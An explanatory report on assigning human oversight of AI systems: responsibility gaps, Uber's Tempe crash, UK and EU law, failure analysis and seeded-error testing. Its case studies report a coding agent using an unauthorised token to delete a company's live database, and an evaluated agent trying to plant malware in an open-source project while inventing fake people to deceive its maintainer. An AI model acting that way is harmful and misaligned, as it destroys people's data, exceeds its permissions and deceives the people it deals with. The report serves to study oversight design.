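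These participants knew their job was to find errors, had about five minutes for each answer and could search the web. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in ordinary life. Designers who rely on users to catch plausible but wrong results should therefore expect them to miss many. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say that listing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability".

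### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when a login failed. It found an access token (a kind of password for software) in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and removed both the live database and its backups, which were stored on the same volume.

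Crane had relied on written rules. Both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's own told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. This made the agent responsible for noticing that an action it was about to take was dangerous. Afterwards, the agent listed the rules it had broken. The list confirms that the rules were in its instructions, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour isn't reliable evidence of what caused that behaviour.

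Other parties could have stopped the deletion, but each had only part of the picture.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane writes that he would never have stored it had he known it could also delete live data. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway's process didn't make it obvious which one to choose and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

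Railway's system checked only that the token was valid. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a program that sent the same request directly had no grace period. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April. So somebody at Railway probably knew about the gap before it affected PocketOS.

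Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before it ran commands. Even a prompt would have shown a command that identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers. An attentive user would have seen that the agent was about to delete something, but might have mistaken the volume for part of the test environment, as the agent apparently did. A classifier with rules like auto mode's would probably have blocked the command, because the agent was using a credential nobody had given it for the task and was destroying data irreversibly. With a 17% miss rate, though, the classifier might have let the command through.

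A monitor that reads finished sessions couldn't have prevented a nine-second deletion, but late detection is still useful if the action can be undone. Crane contacted Railway publicly within ten minutes of the deletion. If the 48-hour grace period had applied, that would have been soon enough, and so would OpenAI's 30 minutes. It didn't apply, so he spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records and emails while customers arrived to collect their cars.

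Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data from its disaster backups within half an hour of its chief executive contacting Crane on the Sunday. Railway has since extended the 48-hour grace period to deletions by programs. Crane told Leib that every tool his industry has built is "for a human in the loop". The website's grace period was one of those tools, and nobody had asked what would happen when the user was an agent.

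### The student who checked the code

In July 2026, a person with no assigned duty helped to stop an agent during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had run a cyber security challenge for agents 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off some of their developers' safety filters.

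In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several people to persuade the volunteer maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, that the code was safe.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, was looking for software projects that might need help, partly to raise his profile. According to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026), he noticed the proposed change and warned on the project's message board that it contained hidden malware. The agent's account denied it, and a second account, in the name of an invented German engineer, supported the denial. Demir told Reuters the replies made him second-guess himself. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain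 attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) says his warning went to the maintainer, who, according to AISI, refused the code.

The maintainer had a duty to check code that strangers offered to the project, but couldn't have known that a government laboratory's agent was behind it. Demir had the evidence, skill and free time that a person needs to carry out a detection duty effectively, but he had no duty to anyone.

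AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the unauthorised behaviour began. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and had stopped every run within an hour. They had the authority and skill to deal with the problem, but no person or system had been assigned to look for it.

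Nobody was responsible for catching this class of error because nobody had listed it. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and didn't expect them to use it against real people. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Oversight arrangements can therefore stop covering a class of error without anyone changing them, because the system they were made for has become more capable.

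AISI cautions that it saw few events, all under very permissive conditions, and that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It has found no evidence of real harm, though it says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. It is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during an evaluation, and requiring staff to justify internet access each time. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

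## Who answers for an error nobody was assigned

The shop's finance director will eventually ask who should answer for the $1,800. Nobody was assigned to watch for repeated small claims, so the director might decide that the AI agent did something unexpected and nobody is to blame. Or the director might blame the clerk, who works on refunds and is the nearest person. People who study automation worry about both outcomes, usually in cases where someone has died.

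### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that when a machine can learn, there can be nobody who is fairly responsible for what it does. People normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible, which is fair as long as they control it. An operator is responsible for a machine that behaves as its manual describes, but not for one whose brakes fail when applied. A learning machine keeps changing after it leaves the factory, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, even in principle. If responsibility requires control and control requires prediction, nobody is responsible. Matthias calls this a "responsibility gap" and thinks it unrealistic to expect society to avoid it by giving up such machines.

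The step about prediction is the weakest. Someone who can't predict a particular error can often foresee that errors of that kind will happen. Uber couldn't have known that its software would fail to recognise one woman on one night in Tempe, but it expected the software to fail sometimes, which is why it employed an operator. Nobody at the shop had to predict the forty claims, either. The agent had a limit on each refund but none on each account, so anyone who thought about it briefly could have seen that one customer might take far more than $500.

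This reply is weaker when overseers didn't foresee that kind of error at all, as when the UK AI Security Institute was surprised by its agents acting against real people. But the institute says it could have reviewed the risk sooner, and people can be held responsible for not doing so.

Another reply is to accept the gap and fill it by law. Matthias (2009), in *From coder to creator*, proposes five criteria for purely legal responsibility, and suggests that "quasi-responsibility", a concept from Bernd Stahl, might also help. The law already makes people pay for harm without blaming them. An employer, for example, often has to pay for an employee's mistake. Similarly, the finance director could charge the $1,800 to the customer service budget without thinking that anyone there had behaved badly. That may be enough for lost parcels, but a family whose relative has died may want to know who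 did wrong.

Elish (2019) raises the opposite worry in *Moral Crumple Zones*. Control over an automated system is spread among designers, managers, software and operators, often far apart in time and place. When something goes wrong, the operator is the person everyone can see, so people may hold the operator responsible for behaviour that the operator could do little to control. Elish compares the operator, who takes the blame and so protects the technology, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

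Elish based the idea on several high-profile accidents and how the media covered them. Discussing Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, Elish remarks that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute. Famous accidents can't show how often operators take blame that belongs elsewhere, but experiments such as Nyilasy and colleagues' also give some support to the claim that observers blame the nearest person too much.

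Operators with limited control still have some control, and they can do a badly designed job carelessly. Blaming them for the carelessness doesn't rule out blaming others for the design. Elish's argument is therefore strongest as an objection to blaming only the operator, and weaker as a reason to excuse the operator altogether.

If Matthias is right, there may be nobody for the finance director to hold responsible. Elish's argument implies that the director should look beyond the clerk to the people who set the agent's limits.

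### The prosecution after Tempe

The aftermath of the Tempe crash is a good test of both arguments, because prosecutors had to consider both the company and the operator.

Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had previously worked with Uber. To avoid a conflict of interest, they passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the attorney for neighbouring Yavapai County. In a letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) reported "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the case. She gave no reasons, but recommended an expert analysis of the collision video to establish what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", and when.

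On 15 September 2020, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, according to the Arizona State Law Journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023, the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge imposed three years of supervised probation, after which the conviction could become a misdemeanour instead of a felony.

NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes the arguments at the hearing. The prosecutor said the operator had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. The defence asked for six months of unsupervised probation and said Uber should share the blame for putting the operator in the car without a second employee. The defence lawyer argued that this arrangement made a crash inevitable.

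The two sides also disagreed about what the operator was doing just before the crash. The authorities said that the operator was streaming a television show and looking down. The defence said that the show was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat, and that the operator was looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on a work phone. If the defence was right, Uber's own tools were part of the distraction, though reading messages in a moving car would still have been dangerous.

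The prosecutor's phrase isn't quite accurate, because Uber's procedures also required the operator to record events on a tablet. But watching the road was the most important task, and the operator knew that.

Matthias's argument doesn't fit the case well. The software discarded a pedestrian's history whenever it reclassified her, and suppressed hard braking for a second, because of how people at Uber had designed it, not because of anything it had learned. Uber's engineers could have predicted both behaviours, and they chose at least the second on purpose.

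Elish's argument fits better, but only in part. The operator had a clear view and at least two seconds to notice the woman and start to respond, so the conviction was for something within the operator's control. But the operator couldn't have known that the software was losing track of the woman, and wasn't responsible for Uber's failure to supervise its staff. The NTSB also listed weak oversight by Arizona's Department of Transportation as a contributing cause. Nobody faced criminal charges for Uber's failure or the department's.

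Uber quickly settled with the woman's family, and Arizona's governor barred it from testing there. Polk may have been right about the law, since poor safety management isn't necessarily a crime. But because she gave no reasons and Uber settled, no one publicly ruled on how much of the responsibility was Uber's.

### Immunity until the car asks for help

The UK has tried to settle such questions before an accident happens. Part 2 of its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, creates a legal role called the user-in-charge. This is a person who sits where they could control an authorised automated car but isn't controlling it because an authorised self-driving feature is on.

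Under section 47, a user-in-charge commits no offence through the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the police can't prosecute the person in the seat. The immunity can end once the car has issued a transition demand (a takeover request) and a set transition period has run out.

| Situation | Can prosecutors charge the person over how the car drives? |
|---|---|
| The car is driving and has made no demand | No |
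| The car has made a demand and the period is running | No |
| The period has ended and the person hasn't taken over | Yes, unless the offence results from the car breaching certain requirements of its authorisation |
| The person has taken over | Yes for their own driving, but not for something the car did earlier if they drive carefully afterwards |

The last row covers cases where, for example, a car pulls out in front of a cyclist and the person in the car grabs the wheel half a second before the collision.

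Section 48 has other exceptions. The immunity doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or a badly parked car that the person has chosen to leave. It also doesn't cover someone who deliberately tampers with the car so that it drives itself where it isn't authorised to, or who knows that somebody else has done so. Someone who is drunk in the driver's seat can still commit an offence, because the immunity concerns only how the car is driven, not the driver's condition.

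The Act also requires the user-in-charge to detect obvious dangers before the car starts driving itself. It is an offence to use an automated car if, when the feature is switched on, it would be obvious to a competent and careful user that the car's state makes it dangerous. For example, the car might have a badly damaged wheel. If the car then kills somebody because of its state, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

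This is a sensible way to divide the duties. The person has to notice a visible defect before the journey and a signal during it, which people can realistically do. They don't have to notice a hazard that the car has missed. If Uber's car had been an authorised vehicle in Britain, the operator would have been immune from prosecution for the way it drove, even if they were watching a television show, because the car sounded its alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

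Companies can still be held responsible for hazards the car misses, because the Act also provides for a regulator that can investigate incidents and penalise them. The immunity makes it harder for a company to blame the person in the seat.

Someone who has been reading may need several seconds to understand the road ahead when the car signals them to take over. If the transition period is too short or the signal too faint, the law will hold people responsible for errors they had no real chance to correct. Section 51 adds to this risk, because a defendant who relies on the immunity must normally prove that the transition period hadn't ended, and would probably need the car's records to do so.

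The rules for authorising cars don't settle this yet. The draft safety principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), published for consultation in June, would require authorised cars to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. But they concern whether a car can drive itself safely and legally, so they leave the safety of the handover to other regulations.

The government had not yet consulted on the details of the authorisation process either. Sections 46 to 48 protect only people in authorised cars, so they couldn't yet protect anyone, even if the government had brought them into force.

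### A computer driver that can be negligent

The British immunity does not cover people in cars that steer and brake by themselves but need constant supervision. They are still legally drivers, and prosecutors treat them that way. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. NHPR's report describes this as probably the first felony case against someone using a partly automated car.

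*The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a law for US states that would also cover these cars, dealing with compensation rather than criminal liability. The law would treat the automated system as a "computer driver" and let victims recover damages if a human who drove the same way would be negligent.

The proposal would make it possible to hold somebody responsible for an error that nobody inside the company had the job of catching. A human driver who detected an obstacle as early as the Tempe car did, and didn't slow down, would very likely be negligent. Under such a rule, the victim's family wouldn't have to find out which engineer wrote the faulty code or which manager should have tested it. (A computer can't pay damages, so the rule works only if a company has to pay for it.)

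It is harder to decide what the human contributed to the harm. Widen and Koopman want the law to specify when an occupant is guilty of contributory negligence, meaning that the occupant's carelessness helped cause the harm. This would depend on which of four modes the car was in: testing, autonomous, supervisory or conventional. When control passes from the computer to the person, transition rules would set when the person becomes primarily responsible for avoiding or limiting harm. So a company couldn't claim that the occupant was careless merely because they were in the driver's seat.

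They worry that without clear limits, companies will use the complicated relationship between person and machine to avoid liability. A manufacturer could respond to every claim by arguing that the human should have stepped in. They also expect courts to settle the matter slowly and to reach different answers in different states.

The supervisory mode will probably cause the most disputes. A law can set when a person becomes responsible, but it can't make them notice a stopped lorry after two uneventful hours. Setting that moment too early will create the crumple zone that Elish describes, while setting it too late may let a driver who ignores the road escape responsibility for a crash that a glance would have prevented.

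### What European overseers must be able to notice

The oversight rules in the EU's AI Act put the main duties on organisations rather than individual overseers. Article 14 requires providers, who develop high-risk AI systems and put them on the market, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the customer to put in place, or do both.

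As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance"
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated outputs
- interpret the outputs correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

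The first item determines which errors overseers should be able to detect, and it is about as broad as "flag anything that looks wrong". It may not cover the forty refunds, since only their total was abnormal.

(A refund agent probably isn't a high-risk system under the Act anyway. The high-risk categories include tools for hiring staff and deciding who gets a loan.)

When an AI system remotely identifies people by their faces or other biometric features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities can be exempt if the law considers the requirement disproportionate.

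Under *Article 26*, the deployer, the organisation using the system, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. An employer who gave an overseer two sheets of paper and no power to change anything would therefore break the rules. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep any system logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk.

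But neither article requires anyone to list the classes of error, assign each to someone, or measure how many the overseers catch. A provider and a deployer could still each assume the other is checking for a certain fault. A regulator might decide such a system isn't "effectively overseen", but it would have to work out for itself which duty was missing.

These rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how they're used, such as for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

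Many systems already on the market or in use before the relevant date will be exempt for longer, because the rules generally apply to them only once their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

Some critics think rules like these do harm. Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight expected of them. Green argues that the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned form of oversight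 works. The public should then be able to review that case before the agency goes ahead.

A lot of evidence supports the first part of the objection, including the mistakes of the radiologists who missed the breast mass and the testers who approved dangerous commands. But human review seems to have prevented many false fraud accusations in Michigan. A state that abolished it because reviewers were unreliable might well accuse more innocent people, unless it also abolished the automated system.

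It is less clear that the AI Act legitimises bad systems. Article 14 requires oversight in addition to the Act's other requirements, particularly to address risks that remain after a provider has met them. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines, so companies can't avoid the rules by adding a person to the process. Without Article 14, a provider would also have less reason to build in a stop button or explain the system's limits to the people who have to watch it.

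There is a good case for keeping the rules and adding Green's demand for evidence. Articles 14 and 26 don't prevent a regulator or a buyer from asking what share of errors the overseers catch. The danger is that an organisation will show that it has appointed and trained an overseer, and everyone will accept this as proof that the system is safe.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, shares much of Green's concern. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) offers practical guidance, not a legal interpretation. It warns against using oversight to justify defective algorithms and against scapegoating overseers when those algorithms fail.

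One of its examples is a system that Polish job centres used from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which received different amounts of help. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some managers discouraged or forbade it. If an adviser let a wrong classification stand, it would have been easy to call this the adviser's decision, though the manager had more control over the result.

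Overseers may also follow their employer's interests. EDPS cites a study of 1,400 professionals in which some received hiring or lending recommendations from a fair AI system and others from an unfair one. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An overseer with the power to correct a biased decision may therefore not want to.

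After a failure, the EDPS wants organisations to look for the underlying cause. If a controller misses an alert, the organisation should ask why there were so many alerts and whether the procedures were good enough, not only why the controller didn't respond. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) turns this into questions EU institutions can use to assess themselves, such as whether an operator can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal, and whether the institution reconsiders its oversight arrangements whenever it updates the system.

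According to the checklist, an institution shouldn't deploy a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm. This is good advice if "intervention" means correcting mistakes, but it makes less sense for planned referrals. An agent designed to send every refund above $500 to a clerk isn't defective just because it sends many. A system that rarely needs correcting is also a problem because people stop watching it, as Uber found. EDPS acknowledges this and recommends second reviewers and periodic attention checks.

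Looking for underlying causes can leave nobody to answer for an error. If every failure is systemic, the manager who ignored a warning can blame the system as easily as the operator who watched television. Chance and bad design do cause accidents, but particular people approve designs, set workloads and decide which checks to pay for. In the shop, a useful review would ask who set a limit on each refund but none on each account, and who could have added one. The clerk could probably identify those people, but wouldn't be one of them.

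## Assigning every class of error to an owner

The shop could have asked who should limit refunds per account before it lost any money. General advice on oversight wouldn't necessarily have prompted the question. AI Forum's *Define Human Oversight Points*, a guide from New Zealand, sensibly tells organisations to define oversight separately for each AI system, document it and keep evaluating it. But it doesn't mention listing the errors that people should look for. A procedure that starts from the errors has six steps:

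1. List the ways the system can fail, and group them into classes.
2. Name an owner for each class.
3. Record the evidence, time and power each owner has.
4. Measure how many errors each owner catches.
5. Name a default owner, who is responsible for errors that fit no listed class.
6. Reassign duties whenever someone removes a layer of checking or changes a model.

### Listing the failures

Engineers already have methods for the first step. One is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the late 1940s. For each step in a process, analysts ask how it could fail, what the effects would be, what could cause the failure and what would reveal it. They then usually score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide which to deal with first.

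To use invented scores, an undeserved refund above $500 in the shop might get 6 for severity, 4 for frequency and 3 for difficulty of detection, since a clerk reads every file, for a product of 72. An undeserved $45 refund might get 2, 7 and 10, for a product of 140. The 10 for difficulty of detection is the useful score, because a failure that nothing would reveal probably has no owner. The products are useful only for sorting the list, since a severity of 6 isn't necessarily three times as bad as a severity of 2.

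FMEA looks at one failure at a time, so analysts who think about a single $45 refund may decide it isn't worth a row. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the American engineer Nancy Leveson developed, starts instead from the losses an organisation wants to avoid. It treats people and software alike as controllers that give instructions and receive feedback, and it has four stages:

- The analysts name the losses and the conditions that could lead to them. The shop could lose money if refunds keep going to someone who isn't owed them.
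- They draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. For example, the head of customer service sets the agent's limits and sees total refunds.
- For each instruction, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late.
- They work out why that could happen.

One instruction on the shop's diagram would be "stop refunds to this account". Harm follows if nobody gives that instruction, and nobody will give it because no report shows refunds per account. STPA therefore reveals the missing owner and the missing evidence together. It also covers failures to act, which approval prompts can't show. For Uber's test car, it would probably have produced the line "operator brakes too late" and led the analysts to the one second when the software suppressed braking without alerting anyone.

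STPA takes more effort than working through a list of steps. A small organisation could use it once for the whole system and keep FMEA for the steps where a failure would be expensive. The list of errors should also include past complaints and near misses. The analysts should split a class if its errors leave different kinds of evidence, as forged receipts and repeated claims do, because one owner may be able to see only some of that evidence.

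### Checking that the owner can do the job

The owner of each class of error should be a named person or post, with a deputy for holidays, or a particular automated monitor. Assigning a class to a department such as customer service leaves nobody in particular responsible for noticing the errors. If a monitor owns a class, a person has to be responsible for noticing when the monitor stops working.

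The shop's record for the forty claims might look like this, again with invented details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Error class | Repeated small false claims from one account |
| Owner | Refund analyst (deputy: senior clerk) |
| Evidence | Weekly list of accounts with more than three refunds |
| Time | Two hours every Monday |
| Power | Can suspend refunds to an account |
| Measured detection | 8 of 10 planted accounts, in March |

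The analyst in the report's first example could flag a problem but not reverse a payment, a weakness that the entry for power would have exposed. Jarmak similarly distinguishes an advisory review, where work can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from a gate, where a rejection changes what happens next. A manager can test which kind of review an owner has by having the owner reject something harmless and checking whether it stops.

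Access to evidence isn't enough if nobody has to act on it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs, and the sample included only failures, so the study can't show how often agents use such evidence successfully. Still, the findings are a good reason to record when the owner will check the evidence, as well as where it is.

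### Choosing the owner who leaves the least loss

Often several parties could own a class, and the choice can be stated formally. Let fᵢ be the frequency of error class i, Lᵢ the average loss from one such error, and mᵢⱼ the share that owner j would miss. Choose one owner for each class so as to

minimise Σ fᵢ × Lᵢ × mᵢⱼ

where j is the owner chosen for class i. The limit is that the time each owner needs for all their classes can't exceed the time they have. This is the residual-risk sum from the coverage table, with a choice of owner and a time limit added.

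Suppose a company runs a coding agent and can assign each class of error to a classifier or a person. The figures below are invented, though the catch rates for destructive commands are close to those Anthropic reported for auto mode and its testers. A wrong business rule in the agent's code might give a discount to the wrong customers. Losses are per 1,000 agent tasks.

| Error class | Loss threatened | Classifier catches | Person catches | Loss left by classifier | Loss left by person |
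|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive commands | 400 | 90% | 15% | 40 | 340 |
| Data leaks | 400 | 95% | 30% | 20 | 280 |
| Wrong business rules | 150 | 20% | 70% | 120 | 45 |
| Total | 950 | | | 180 | 665 |

With three classes and two possible owners, there are eight ways to divide the work. The best division gives the classifier the commands and the leaks and gives the person the business rules, which leaves a loss of 40 + 20 + 45 = 105. A company that replaced its human reviewers with the classifier would lose much less than before, but still 75 more than under the best division.

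The person's time is also limited. If checking a task for wrong business rules takes a minute, 1,000 tasks take nearly 17 hours. A person with only eight hours could check 480 of them and would catch about a third of these errors instead of 70%, so the total loss would rise to about 160. Using those hours to check for destructive commands after the classifier would be a waste, because it would reduce the loss by only 15% of 40, or 6, even if the person's misses were independent of the classifier's.

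The formula leaves out wages. If each unit of loss is a dollar, 17 hours of work saves only $75, which isn't worth the wages, but if each unit is $1,000, the same work saves $75,000 and is well worth paying for.

Rough catch rates are enough to decide who owns each class of error. For example, the classifier should stay responsible for catching destructive commands unless its catch rate falls below the person's 15%. But a company with many tasks may not have even rough figures at first. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) studies this problem for customer analytics, where a firm has to divide a fixed budget for human checking before it knows which tasks its AI does reliably.

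### How much checking a target requires

Some researchers have turned the question round and calculated how much human review a system needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system stated its confidence, and the cases below a threshold went to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

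(share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases) + (share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy).

The researchers set the threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. To pass, an arrangement had to be at least 76% reliable with 95% confidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone (72.8% and 72.5%), but GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. The published figures imply it was right on about 84% of the cases people didn't review, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

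Chatrath and colleagues did not test real reviewers. They assumed that reviewers would get 90% of cases right, and this assumption capped the reliability of any arrangement at 90%. They also calculated that reviewers would need to be 67.7% accurate for the Sonnet 5 arrangement to pass and 80.5% accurate for the GPT-5.4 one. A hospital could check whether its own reviewers reach the required accuracy on the cases they would receive, which may be harder than average.

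Reviewers can't choose what to skip if an AI system doesn't state its confidence. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six kinds of financial paperwork through four AI models and allowed at most 1% of the output to contain errors after review. When the model stated no confidence, people had to check everything. When it had to cite its sources and state its confidence, they had to check 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 tests. Having the model check its own work as well reduced this to 44%, but errors stayed within the limit in only 16 of 20 tests, and the process took more than twice as long as the plain version.

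Longer outputs also need more checking. Suppose a report has an even chance of being entirely correct and otherwise contains two false claims. A checker picks claims at random and finds nothing wrong. According to *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), the checker must have read 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, for the report to be at least 80% likely to be correct. If the 80-claim report does contain two false claims, someone who reads 40 has about a 25% chance of missing both, so the probability that the report is correct is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25), or about 80%. Raising the target to 90% requires reading 7 claims out of 10, or 53 out of 80. A manager who lets an agent write longer reports should therefore give the owner more time to check them.

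### Breast screening in Sweden

A Swedish trial has tested a division of work like this. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that standard reading or to a system in which an AI's risk score determined the number of readers. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more.

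*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) reported interim results for the first 80,000 women. The table gives the results for the half whose examinations went through the AI system.

| AI score | Examinations | Readers | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | About 5,000 |
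| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 |
| None | 306 | 2 | 0 | – |

The second reader spent almost all their time on the 7% of examinations that contained 85% of the cancers found. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings than in the other half of the trial. Examinations that the AI failed to score went back to standard reading, so they had a default owner.

The final results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

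The main test was the number of interval cancers, since giving most women only one reader might have let more cancers through. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a 12% reduction. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the totals as 82 and 93. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the new arrangement passed.

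This is strong evidence that a well-designed split can save a lot of work without missing more cancers. It doesn't show that the split caused the extra detection, because the radiologists also got the AI's scores and marks. An earlier analysis that Lång and colleagues cite found that two readers detect slightly more cancers than one, so the improvement probably came from the AI's help rather than removing a reader.

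The safeguards may also have mattered. A radiologist looked at every examination, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. The researchers could also have stopped the trial if detection had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The trial used one AI system at a single reading centre, so a hospital with less experienced staff might get worse results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) adds that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm.

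### Measuring detection with seeded errors

The Swedish researchers could count missed cancers because doctors diagnosed them later, but many organisations never find out what their overseers missed. Checking a random sample of finished work doesn't help much when errors are rare. In an example from Jarmak, 20 items out of 1,000 are defective, so a sample of 100 contains about two defects. Missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

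Seeded errors solve this, because the organisation decides how many there are. For years, airports have used a system called threat image projection, which adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. If the security officer reports the threat, the system immediately shows that it was planted, and the officer checks the bag again without the added image.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted threat images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The system added them to about 3% of bags. Roughly 100 images per officer were enough to compare groups of officers, as long as the images weren't too easy. To judge an individual fairly, for example before ordering retraining, the airport needed about 210 on average.

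A shop would take a while to reach those numbers. If a clerk reads 50 files a day and 3% of them are planted, reaching 100 planted files takes just over three months, and each class of error needs its own 100. But choosing an owner may take far fewer planted errors. With 20 planted destructive commands, the person in the coding example would catch about 3 and the classifier about 18, which is plenty to show which one catches more.

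Planted errors are useful only if they resemble real ones. Buser and colleagues compared officers' results on planted images with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers who did better on the planted images also did better in the covert tests. But officers caught a smaller share of the smuggled items than of the planted images, 79% on average, so their scores on planted images overstated how well they would detect real threats. Earlier research found that about a third of the planted images at one airport looked unrealistic.

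The airport's data couldn't show how often officers raised false alarms, because officers also stop bags for ordinary reasons, such as too much liquid. An organisation should therefore plant some harmless cases that look suspicious and count how many the owner wrongly flags. It also has to make sure that planted refunds never pay out and planted commands never run.

The owner should see planted errors alongside the AI's usual output. Sánchez reviews studies in which doctors' accuracy fell sharply when an AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. A clerk who catches a forged receipt in a training exercise may miss one when the agent has already marked the claim as genuine.

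### Errors that fit no class

All this depends on the list of failures, and no such list is complete. If the coding agent can also cause a kind of error that nobody listed, with a threatened loss of 100 per 1,000 tasks, and nobody catches any of it, the loss under the best split rises from 105 to 205, while the company still believes it is 105.

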